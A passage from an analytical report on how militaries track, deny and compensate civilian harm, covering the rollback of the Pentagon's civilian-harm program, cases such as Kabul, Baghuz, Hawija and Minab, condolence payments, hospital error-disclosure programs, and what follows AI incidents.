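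Even less data is available on the African Union's force in Somalia. The UN Security Council was pressing for a Civilian Casualty Tracking, Analysis and Response Cell by 2013, but the cell started work only in 2015. As its name indicates, it also had a duty to respond to the people harmed. Each country in the force remained responsible for disciplining its own soldiers, so the cell depended on the national contingents to report incidents and cooperate with inquiries. The cell published little data that outsiders could use to judge whether it made any difference.

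### The American plan

After newspapers exposed botched US airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon released a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be finished by September 2025. The plan provided for assessment staff at the regional commands, a shared database, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and research. It also expanded red teams, whose members challenge the assumptions behind a proposed strike.

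The Pentagon's 2023 instruction turned much of this into standing policy. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) explains that the instruction adopted the "more likely than not" standard and quarterly public reports. The coalition had already used that standard in Iraq and Syria, so the more important changes were to who had to look for civilian harm and where.

Each command now had to appoint a coordinator and maintain an assessment cell during a crisis or conflict, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025. (The Trump administration revived the department's old name that year.) Officers had to carry out assessments even when an operation was secret, identify causes, and collect relevant information from outside the military, including from public sources. Commanders could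 investigate possible misconduct separately, which should make soldiers less afraid to cooperate with an assessment.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found serious problems with the plan that began well before the second Trump administration. Its steering committee didn't assign responsibility for each action until December 2024. The committee relied on offices to report their own progress in a tool that one official admitted contained incomplete and inaccurate data. Few commands had practiced using their assessment cells. The Joint Staff, which supports the top military officers, had not set minimum standards for assessments, such as a list of questions to answer or sources to check. The database was officially on schedule for October 2025, but people who tested it found it unusable.

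The Pentagon also had not decided how to tell whether the plan was succeeding. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, recommended that it set performance goals and measures, but the Pentagon disagreed. Without those goals and measures, even a fully staffed program might have ended up like the Afghan one, in which casualties fell but nobody could confidently explain why.

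By February 2025, the department had mostly completed six or seven of the 11 objectives (the inspector general gives both numbers) and partly completed the others. By the end of September, it had fully implemented none. The Joint Staff disputed this, saying that one objective, setting up the steering committee, had been complete since December 2024. The inspector general disagreed, partly because the committee had stopped meeting.

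### The rollback

The senior officers whose operations the program examined favored keeping at least part of it. In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked them to choose among cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and eliminating the program. Nine chose the 65 percent cut, the smallest reduction offered, and two asked to keep everything, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command argued that the staff made its strikes more precise and that cuts would raise the risk of hitting the wrong target.

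That February, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the head of the Army, which hosted the Center of Excellence, each proposed eliminating the center or cutting it sharply. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the uncertainty had already stopped much of the work. The Army stopped paying for the database, and staff left or moved to other jobs. One command official told the DoD Inspector General that the command didn't want to spend resources on a program that might soon change.

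The Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to its unreleased annual report, which Turse describes. Defense One reports that the program fell from just under 200 people across the military to about two dozen, some of them part-time. The Pentagon had earlier estimated that the plan needed $72.8 million, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*. Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon spent any of that on civilian harm.

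The cuts soon affected the first step, receiving an allegation. After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, which covers the region, but the command had no way to receive such reports, Turse writes. The Pentagon told Airwars to send them to the Center of Excellence. Defense officials say the center's remaining staff are not allowed to investigate major incidents.

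Central Command had one person left on its civilian harm team during the war with Iran. In May 2026, its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation arising from 13,629 munitions. When a senator asked, he said the command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools. Five days later, Just Security reports, he told a House committee that his team had spent the weekend on those reports and had matched only one to a US strike. A team can search strike logs in a weekend, but it can't do much about errors in them in that time.

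Other militaries have continued the work. The Netherlands has announced that it will publish its civilian harm assessments as it completes them, according to Thompson and colleagues. The United States co-founded the group of allies that met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 to discuss protecting civilians, but it sent no delegation to the meeting (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

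### What the law protected

Congress had written the Center of Excellence into law, which probably saved it from closure. In May 2025, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal that law, but the law remains in force. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, argued that the department was obeying it because the center still had full-time staff. The DoD Inspector General replied that the law also gives the center specific tasks, and recommended a plan for carrying them out. Colby said the plan was unnecessary, and the inspector general couldn't force him to write one.

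Policy officials refused to let the inspector general's evaluators watch a steering committee meeting or use the progress-tracking tool. The administration had also abruptly dismissed the previous inspector general, and Just Security notes concerns about the successor's independence. The office still published its criticism, without which much less of this information would be public.

A harm-tracking unit is therefore easy to dismantle if the organization it examines also controls its budget, staff and access to records. Support from the people closest to the work may not be enough to protect it, since the commanders tried to keep the program and failed. They may still recover part of it, because in April 2026 Colby proposed restoring 70 full-time posts and moving the center from the Army to the Joint Staff. The Joint Staff would be more supportive, but a future secretary could cut the center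 again in the same way.

An AI developer's incident team is in an even weaker position. The company's engineers may value the team, but an executive can reassign its staff at any time, and usually no law requires the company to have such a team or requires anyone to report that it has been disbanded.

Laws that require a published result may be harder to undermine than laws that require an office. Congress also requires an annual count of civilian casualties, and the Pentagon still delivered one for 2025. It acknowledged 153 deaths, all from three operations in Yemen. It visited no sites and interviewed no witnesses for any of these operations because, it said, the area was contested. It relied on intelligence, imagery and public reports. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, counts 208 deaths from the same campaign, drawing on the work of a field team from Mwatana, a Yemeni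 human rights group, that visited several of the sites. Central Command was still assessing 15 incidents, which may account for some of the 55-death difference.

The same annual report shows that more thorough investigation can uncover civilian harm even years later. After site visits and witness interviews, the department acknowledged that a January 2018 raid in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, had killed eight civilians and injured 14. Africa Command reopened the case of a 2018 airstrike in Somalia when civil society groups sent new information. It reexamined the footage with new methods and found that the strike had killed a teenage boy as well as the woman and child whose deaths the command had already acknowledged.

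## How militaries deny civilian harm and what has made them admit it

Militaries that don't want to admit harming civilians tend to give one of six answers. The simplest is that they have no record of a strike, which was the coalition's most common reason for rejecting allegations in Iraq and Syria. The United States similarly denies carrying out a February 2026 attack on a sports hall in Lamerd, Iran, that killed 22 people, five of them children. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission found grounds to believe that the weapons were PrSM missiles, an American type.

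A military can also call an allegation not credible, as the coalition in effect did for three years with the substation in Mosul. Officials sometimes say the same of the accuser. When the UN mission published its findings on Iran, the State Department said it did not consider the report credible, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

Militaries also deny civilian harm by admitting the deaths but reclassifying the dead as combatants. US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific killed more than 120 people in 2025. Two officials told The Intercept that the Pentagon found none of them were civilians (*Total Whitewash*, 2026). The administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists", but a senior officer said in a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking.

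A fourth answer is that the strike was lawful. A strike can be lawful even if it killed civilians, because an honest mistake is usually not a crime, so this answer leaves open whether any died. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, accepts the high bar for war crimes but points out that it leaves people harmed by accident without a remedy.

Officials can also blame someone else, as President Trump did when he said Iran had bombed its own school in Minab. Or they can leave the investigation open, as Central Command did after a US attack on a migrant detention center in Yemen in 2025, when it said it was still assessing all reports of harm. In 2026, the Pentagon attributed 68 deaths to the attack in its report on the previous year, according to one of the officials cited by The Intercept.

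Any of these answers can be honest. A force that didn't bomb a street should say so, and some investigations do take months. Telling caution from concealment requires comparing what officials said with what they knew at the time. Four cases allow that comparison.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired on a white Toyota in a family's courtyard. Central Command announced that the strike had removed an imminent threat to the airport and that it had no indications of civilian casualties. It cited large secondary explosions as evidence that the car had been full of explosives. Three days later General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called the attack a "righteous strike".

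The *New York Times* published its own investigation on 10 September. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and security camera footage showed him loading containers of water into the car. A week later Central Command admitted that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Officials called the strike a "tragic mistake". Crootof compares this with "tragic incident", the phrase used for a 2015 US strike that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility.

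The admission took 19 days, which is very fast for these cases. Reporters could reach the house, and Ahmadi had colleagues who could explain nearly every stop he had made that day. But the military had known much more than it said. In January 2023 the *Times* published records it had obtained by suing. They showed that, days before Milley spoke, analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and had concluded within three hours that at least three children were dead.

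### Baghuz, March 2019

On 18 March 2019, US jets bombed a crowd beside the Euphrates at Baghuz, Syria, the last territory the Islamic State held. A secret special operations unit had called in the strike as self-defense, which let the unit skip much of the usual vetting. Staff at the air operations center in Qatar were watching a drone feed, and one of them typed in a chat that the bombs had just hit 50 women and children. An early assessment put the death toll at about 70. An Air Force lawyer reported a possible war crime and asked for an investigation.

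The public heard nothing about this. The unit assessed its own strike and counted only four civilians among the dead. The Pentagon's inspector general began an inquiry, but its report was delayed, and then all mention of Baghuz was removed. The lawyer eventually wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee. An evaluator in the inspector general's office who had pressed the case lost his job.

Central Command acknowledged the strike in November 2021, two years and eight months later, after the *Times* sent it the findings of an investigation. The command said the strike was legitimate and killed 80 people: 16 fighters, four civilians, and 60 others whose status it could not determine, partly because women and children sometimes took up arms for the Islamic State.

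The Pentagon then ordered a new review, which in May 2022 put the number of dead at 56. It classified 52 as fighters, including a child, and four as civilians (a woman and three children). Every man who died was therefore counted as a fighter. The count of four civilian dead matched what the unit had first reported. That count may be right, but it depends heavily on how the reviewers classified people they could see only on video. The review criticized how the military had handled the original reports but found no violation of the law of war.

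### Hawija, June 2015

Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, on the night of 2 June 2015. The explosives inside went off and destroyed much of the surrounding neighborhood. Later that month, the US military told the Dutch defense ministry that reports of civilian deaths were credible. On 23 June the defense minister, Jeanine Hennis, told parliament that as far as she knew, Dutch strikes had caused no civilian casualties.

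For the next four years the coalition acknowledged deaths at Hawija but would not say which country's aircraft had caused them. The Netherlands said naming places and dates could endanger its pilots and operations. A survivor could therefore find out that the coalition had destroyed her house, but not which government to approach.

The Dutch news organizations NOS and NRC identified the Netherlands as responsible in October 2019. Hennis's successor, Ank Bijleveld, confirmed it on 4 November and conceded that Hennis had given parliament wrong information. She said about 70 people had died, including both fighters and civilians. Researchers from the peace organization PAX, the Iraqi group Al-Ghad and Utrecht University later interviewed survivors and counted at least 85 civilian deaths.

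The government also appointed an independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister. It reported in January 2025, nearly ten years after the bombing, and criticized both the Dutch reliance on American intelligence and the ministry's failure to inform parliament properly. The ministry had told the commission that footage from the mission no longer existed, but it found some of the footage weeks after the commission reported.

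### Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

Outsiders established the main facts quickly. By 2 March, New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) had checked and rejected online claims that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had bombed the school. By 7 March, Human Rights Watch (2026) had verified 14 videos and photographs from the site and reviewed about 40 satellite images covering 25 years.

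The military was learning the same things. On 5 March, Reuters reported that an initial internal inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the finding six days later and reported a probable intelligence error. A source told CNN that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. In public, Trump blamed Iran and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawk missiles, though nobody else is known to believe it has them.

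The official position changed slowly after that. Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. An official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That could plausibly explain the delay, but in July another official told CNN that Central Command had "locked down the investigation" and that nobody had conducted a detailed analysis. By then, the Pentagon had not ordered the standard intelligence review, according to Crust News's summary of the CNN report.

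By June, Trump said "Mistakes are made; war is nasty." NBC reported that the Pentagon might classify the findings (carried by Reader Supported News, *Pentagon*). The government admitted only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighboring Revolutionary Guard base.

In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that US forces had aimed at the building and had been reckless in failing to check what it was, but it did not accuse them of knowingly attacking children. On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the Pentagon's nearly finished report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released the findings on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

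### What is known about AI's part in Minab

US forces used AI to choose targets in the campaign. Senior officials said the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources, helped identify top-priority targets and select weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Central Command also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Maven, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

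There is also good evidence that the military relied on old information about the school. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, but images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance. A Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as part of the base. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the listing as early as 2019 but the military kept revalidating the school as a target. This makes it very unlikely that Claude or any other recent tool created the error.

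It is much less certain whether AI helped the error go uncorrected until the attack. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and that Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that in September Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review who listed overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts among the causes.

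Both accounts could be right. People could have left a wrong entry in a database, and software could then have moved it to the top of a list so quickly that nobody looked at a recent photograph. This is conjecture, because no public record shows whether Maven ranked the school as a target, whether Claude processed the entry, or how long anyone spent checking it.

A finding of "overreliance on AI" also suits an institution that wants to spread the blame. Crootof warned in April that blaming the technology would be tempting, and argued that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was at fault. The Pentagon has a further reason to blame AI because it had fallen out publicly with Anthropic days before the strike, and Anthropic has a reason to resist that explanation. The logs would help settle whether overreliance on AI was to blame, but the Pentagon has not released them.

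The military has disclosed AI's role in particular strikes before. After US attacks in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped find the targets. Outside reports put civilian deaths at up to three, and the Pentagon later admitted one casualty, according to Airwars. Neither count shows whether the software contributed to the harm. Larry Lewis, the analyst who wrote the 2013 study for the Joint Staff, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", since a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI can't know whether it is making things better or worse.

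### Official counts and outside counts

To see how much harm official figures miss overall, one has to compare them with outside totals for the same campaign, because single cases can't show this. The outside figures below come from Airwars, the Yemen Data Project and Costs of War, and the Iran figures are from The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026).

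| Campaign | Official count | Outside count |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition in Iraq and Syria, from 2014 | about 1,400 civilians killed | more than 8,000 |
| United States in Yemen, 2025 | 153 civilians killed | 208 to 238 |
| United States and Israel in Iran, to May 2026 | 1 incident (US strikes only) | more than 300 incidents |

The figures for Iran are the least comparable, because Airwars's count includes Israeli strikes and unconfirmed reports. Even so, a figure of one is implausible for a campaign of that size. Admiral Cooper told the Senate there was "no way" to corroborate the reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

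The gap for Yemen is much smaller. The detention center alone accounts for 68 of the deaths the Pentagon acknowledged, so the gap may come mostly from smaller strikes that drew less attention.

An official count can also be low because of what it leaves out. The Pentagon reported that its operations caused no civilian casualties anywhere in 2022. US forces carried out far fewer airstrikes that year than at the height of the war against the Islamic State, so the number was bound to be low. But in February 2022 they raided a house in Atmeh, Syria, to capture the group's leader, and local rescuers found at least 13 people dead, including six children. US officials said the leader had blown himself up along with his family. If so, it was reasonable to leave those deaths out of a count of people killed by American forces, but a reader who saw only the count would not know that children had died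 in an American raid.

Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 bombing sites in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (2017), before Khan checked the coalition's files on the ground. They found that about one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. They started from places that bombs had hit rather than from allegations, so false reports from activists can't explain their result. It may not hold for the whole campaign, since they studied only a few areas.

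### Testing the military's reasons

Militaries give four main reasons for caution about admitting civilian harm, all of them real problems: they often can't reach the site, some claims are false, the enemy exploits admissions, and much of the evidence is secret.

Lack of access is the strongest reason for incomplete totals, but it does not explain every failure to disclose harm. US investigators could not investigate on the ground in Minab or most of Yemen, and the Islamic State held Hawija until 2017. The Dutch government, however, stayed silent for two years after that, and in Kabul analysts recognized dead children in aerial footage within hours. Outside groups facing the same dangers interviewed survivors in places where the military interviewed no one.

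Early casualty claims also deserve some suspicion. Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 adults had died in Minab. In April the local prosecutor revised the total to 156, including 120 pupils. In July a letter from US senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), still cited reports of at least 175 dead. A military would have been right to withhold a death toll in the first week, but uncertainty about the toll did not justify blaming Iran for the missiles.

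Fear of handing an enemy propaganda explains less of the reluctance to admit harm than officials suggest. Iran has used Minab against the United States for months without an American admission, and in late November its UN ambassador was still condemning the American use of AI in the war. An early acknowledgment would have given Iran something to quote, but it would also have kept the United States from making a false accusation that it later had to abandon.

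The need for secrecy can justify withholding a pilot's name, the quality of a camera or the location of a source. It may have justified some of the Dutch silence about Hawija during the air campaign. It can't justify giving parliament an incorrect answer, and it is a poor reason to withhold the number of dead at a school when anyone can see the school's location and ruins in satellite images.

In all four cases, officials had evidence of civilian harm before they or their superiors denied it or kept quiet. But these cases are not typical. They became famous because someone obtained the internal records or persuaded officials to talk, so they are more likely to involve knowing concealment. Among the hundreds of routine rejections in the coalition's files, careless searches and missing footage probably explain more of the gap than deceit does.

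### When exposure is not enough

The admissions over Kabul, Baghuz and Hawija came after journalists had gathered enough evidence to make their case without the military's help. For the Baghuz story, the journalists also needed insiders who had kept records and were willing to lose their careers. Exposure worked partly because the governments of the time were embarrassed to keep denying what newspapers had shown.

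In Minab, outsiders exposed the American role within two weeks, but the U.S. government still has not formally acknowledged killing anyone there. Exposure was almost certain, but the government faced almost no liability and almost no penalty for concealment, so better detection gave it almost no reason to report.

A Senate defense bill would withhold much of Hegseth's travel budget until he hands over unredacted investigations of civilian harm, including the one on Minab, according to an Associated Press report carried by WOKV. The sum is trivial for the Pentagon, but the penalty would fall on the office of the person who decides whether to release the findings.

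## Payments and apologies without an admission of fault

A condolence payment is money a military gives to a harmed person or family without admitting legal liability. Armed forces also call it an ex gratia or solatia payment, depending partly on which budget it comes from. Such payments ought to make it easier for a commander to be candid about harm, because the commander can help a family without conceding a legal claim.

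### How a condolence payment works

Foreigners harmed by the US military can claim formal compensation under the Foreign Claims Act of 1942, but the act excludes harm from combat. It also excludes people the military considers unfriendly and gives claimants no way to appeal, as Hunke explains in a guide for the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC). In 2006, US soldiers accidentally fired mortars that killed three children. A relative received $35,000 because this happened outside combat, according to The Intercept's *The U.S. Military Often Kills Civilians — and Rarely Offers Compensation*. The relative would have received nothing under the act if the soldiers had been firing at insurgents.

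Condolence payments are meant to fill that gap. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Interim Regulations for Condolence or Sympathy Payments to Friendly Civilians*, issued in 2020, cover deaths, injuries and property damage caused by US forces, by a coalition that includes them, or by a military organization supporting them. Families can't apply for a payment, and a commander decides whether to offer one. Payments are usually between $2,500 and $5,000, though one in 2019 was $131.

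The rules for military condolence payments usually state that payment is not an admission of liability, fault or negligence. As Simmons (2022) points out in *Amends and Reparations for Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, they still allow a military to say that it caused the harm and regrets it. A payment can therefore come with a full acknowledgment, a vague expression of sympathy or no explanation.

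The American rules also require payments to be "consistent with mission objectives" and to help maintain friendly relations with local people. InterAction's *Making Amends for Civilian Harm* criticizes this condition for putting US strategy ahead of victims.

### Money authorized and money paid

Since 2020, Congress has authorized up to $3 million a year for these payments. At $5,000 each, that would cover 600 of them.

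In 2019, under earlier rules, the Pentagon made 611 payments, but Defense One (2020) found that only 71 were for deaths or injuries caused by US forces. Another 336 were for damaged property, and most of the rest went to families of Afghans killed or hurt while helping US troops. The military made 65 of those 71 payments in Afghanistan and the other six in Iraq, according to The Intercept (2020). US airstrikes caused more than 750 documented civilian casualties in Afghanistan alone that year. One payment can cover several victims, so these figures don't give an exact payment rate, but most victims' families probably received nothing.

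The Pentagon paid nobody in 2020, the first year of the $3 million fund, though by its own count US forces killed 23 civilians that year. Annie Shiel of CIVIC told The Intercept (2021) she found it confounding that the department had "repeatedly failed to make substantial use of those funds".

The United States military made 1,580 payments from 2015 to 2019, and all but six went to Afghans, Lawfare reports. They came to just under $4.9 million, or about $3,100 each. Lack of money clearly doesn't explain why so few went to people elsewhere. Lack of access explains some of it, since an officer on the ground can inspect a house and hand over cash, and an air force can't. But commanders also have more reason to pay when their soldiers must patrol past the family's house the next day. The United States had more than 165,000 troops in Iraq in 2007 and about 2,500 in 2021, most of them inside protected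 bases.

### What the payments achieve

Commanders hoped that paying families would make revenge less likely. Daniel Silverman tested this in *Too Late to Apologize?* (2020), using records of 4,046 condolence payments to Iraqi civilians. He compared the payments with insurgent attacks in the same districts over time, which helps separate the effect of the money from lasting differences between calm and violent places. He found that the payments reduced insurgent violence.

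The finding is useful, but the payments were not randomly assigned. Units that compensate families may also drive more carefully and search houses more politely, and either habit could reduce attacks. Officers may also find it easier to reach families where fighting has already begun to ease. The number of attacks also doesn't show whether a widow who received $2,500 saw it as an apology or an insult.

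Thomas Gregory, a political scientist, objects to judging the payments by their military results. He argues in *The costs of war* (2019) that they functioned as a "weapons system" and devalued Afghans and Iraqis by treating them as a means to an end. The US Army used similar language in the title of a handbook, *Commander's Guide to Money as a Weapons System*. Coalition forces spent more than $50 million on these payments in Afghanistan and Iraq. The later record supports part of Gregory's argument, because the payments nearly stopped once ground troops left, although airstrikes kept killing civilians.

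CIVIC's complaints are more practical. Payments varied widely even within one country, and some families refused the money because it was so small compared with their loss. Others were offended by the idea of putting a price on a relative's life. Simmons warns against policies that pay less for a death than for a damaged vehicle. A published scale could solve many of these problems. According to Just Security, the 2020 rules did set standard payment levels.

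A more serious objection is that payments can replace accountability. Simmons notes that some people see them as "blood money" that keeps allegations away from courts. Brigadier General Rich Gross, whom Gregory interviewed, said he would "really strongly push back" on the claim that the military paid people to avoid investigating war crimes. Even if he is right about motives, a payment made before an investigation can reduce the pressure on officials to conduct one. Simmons recommends that a payment never end an investigation or reduce what a state owes if it broke the law, and that every payment include an acknowledgment of the harm.

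Both CIVIC authors still want militaries to pay. A family that has lost its main earner needs money whether or not the strike was lawful, and a court could take years to decide.

### The Dutch payments for Mosul

In September 2015, an airstrike on a house in Mosul killed Bassim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. After the *New York Times* took up his case, US officials apologized to him and offered $15,000, which he refused. The Netherlands, whose pilot had dropped the bombs, paid him almost €1 million in 2020, The Intercept reports. The Dutch government did not disclose the sum, according to infonews.ca's *Dutch government compensates victim of airstrike in Iraq*. It called the payment a "voluntary offer" and accepted no liability.

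Razzo's lawyer, Liesbeth Zegveld, says he would otherwise have sued and won. She has an interest in saying so, but the threat was realistic. In 2022 a Dutch court ruled against the state over a 2007 attack on an Afghan housing compound, and the state agreed to pay, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Investigation into suspected civilian casualties*. "Voluntary" payments seem to be much larger when the victim could otherwise take the case to court.

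The Netherlands went further in March 2026, when Defense Minister Dilan Yeşilgöz told parliament that Dutch F-16s had very probably killed seven civilians in Mosul ten years earlier. The jets had bombed a university building that the coalition believed was an Islamic State headquarters. Yeşilgöz apologized to the victims' relatives and offered them money.

Her letter, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), explains how the ministry reached that conclusion. Ministry investigators visited the site and interviewed Iraqis, who said the dead had come back to move their belongings to another home. The intelligence was seven weeks old. The letter says the building was a legitimate target based on the information available in 2016, but that in hindsight the Dutch should not have attacked it. It blames none of the personnel. The ministry could therefore admit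 the mistake and pay for it without conceding that anyone had broken the law.

The US military had rejected the same allegation in 2017 without telling the Dutch. When the Dutch sent their new evidence, Central Command stood by its rejection and gave no substantive explanation.

The Dutch offer also had limits. Two people suffered burns while trying to reach relatives inside the building. The ministry refused to respond to their injuries, partly because it didn't consider them a direct result of the bombing, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*.

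In June 2026, Yeşilgöz refused individual payments to the victims of the much deadlier strike on Hawija, where her predecessor had apologized in person. She said that such payments could set a precedent and would be hard to make without being arbitrary, according to Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026). The government maintains that the strike was lawful and instead pays for projects for the whole community.

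Critics in parliament doubted the practical argument. One member cited journalists who had found a compensation office in Hawija with records of the victims, and said the ministry knew about the office but had never contacted it (Tweede Kamer's *Addendum op het rapport van de Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija*). The number of victims probably matters more, because paying two families in Mosul is cheap and Hawija has far more victims. A company whose chatbot has hurt thousands of people would face the same temptation to apologize to all of them without paying compensation.

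### Hospitals that admit mistakes

Militaries can experiment with apologies because courts rarely make them pay. Hospitals face real liability, so their experience is a better guide for companies.

In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. When a patient is harmed, staff investigate. If poor care caused the injury, the hospital apologizes and offers compensation, and unlike with a condolence payment, it admits fault. If the care was reasonable, the hospital explains what happened and defends itself in court if necessary.

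In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared claims from before and after the disclosure program began.

| Measure at Michigan | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits or stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient visits or stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
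| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Total liability costs, adjusted for the number of patients, fell by about 59 percent. These results surprised many people. Three years earlier, David Studdert and colleagues had predicted that disclosure would probably raise hospitals' costs, because most patients injured by poor care never sue and telling them about that care would prompt new claims.

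The study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims may have been falling across Michigan anyway. It also doesn't show how patients fared. Spending on their compensation fell by about as much as total costs did, which could mean that the hospitals injured fewer people, or that patients who got a quick offer settled for less than a court would have given them.

Evidence from Massachusetts is less dramatic and probably more reliable. Kachalia and colleagues (2018) compared four hospitals there that adopted a similar program with hospitals that hadn't. New claims and legal defense costs improved relative to earlier trends at some of the four. Most other measures showed no significant change, and liability didn't get worse at any of them. Michelle Mello and colleagues (2017) found that 91 percent of the cases the program handled didn't qualify for compensation, and only 5 percent led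 to a claim or lawsuit. When the hospitals did pay, the median was $75,000. These results suggest that such programs don't cost hospitals much, though they may not save money.

All these hospitals chose to take part, so they may have been unusually well run. Their patients also knew that they had been in a hospital and had come out worse, and they could ask for their records. People harmed by an AI system often lack both that knowledge and the ability to request records.

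### Why protecting the apology is not enough

By 2019, 39 US states and the District of Columbia had apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. Most protect only expressions of sympathy. If a doctor says "I'm sorry this happened. I gave you the wrong dose", the patient's lawyer can usually quote the second sentence in court but not the first.

Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi studied the effect of state apology laws in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), using eight years of an insurer's records that covered 90 percent of US physicians in one specialty. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for physicians who didn't regularly perform surgery, but made no substantial difference for those who did.

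Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu reached a more favorable conclusion in *Does Sorry Work?* (2011). They found that apology laws led to faster settlements and lower payments, especially for severe injuries. But they relied on a federal database that lists only claims that ended in a payment, so they couldn't use it to measure whether the laws led more patients to make claims. The later study is better evidence on that point.

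An apology law can backfire because a patient may first learn of a mistake from the apology, yet receive no money. She can't quote the apology in court, but she can hire a lawyer, obtain her records and prove the mistake another way. A hospital that discloses the error and offers compensation gives her a reason not to sue.

An apology that expresses sympathy without admitting fault can also irritate people. In *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003), Jennifer Robbennolt asked people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and then offered a settlement. With no apology, 52 percent leaned toward accepting, compared with 73 percent when the cyclist apologized and took responsibility. Only 35 percent did when he expressed sympathy alone, which is what most apology laws protect. The injuries were imaginary, so the percentages may not carry over to real patients, but a company that offers only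 sympathy should expect some of the same irritation.

### What follows an AI harm

Victims of AI systems rarely get both an admission of fault and an offer of redress. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened after each of 1,060 cases from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies.

| What followed | Share of cases |
|---|---|
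| A public statement by the responsible party | 51% |
| An investigation | 34% |
| A lawsuit or other legal action | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% |
| A change to the system's design | 11% |
| A fine, dismissal or other penalty | 11% |
| A change in law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Discontinuation of the product or feature | 4% |

The study reports "acknowledgment" in 54 percent of cases, but that category includes denials and excuses as well as apologies, and also protests by the public. When a driver sued Tesla over a crash, for example, the company released vehicle logs that suggested the driver was to blame, and the study counts this as a public statement. It has no separate figure for apologies, but the share of cases in which a company admitted that its system had caused harm must be lower than 54 percent, possibly much lower.

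Developers and other AI companies made public statements in 46 percent of cases and paid compensation in 5 percent. Some payments were large, such as $10.5 million from a background-check company and its subsidiary to people with inaccurate records. A court in Milan ordered Google to pay much less, €3,800, to an entrepreneur whose reputation its autocomplete suggestions had damaged.

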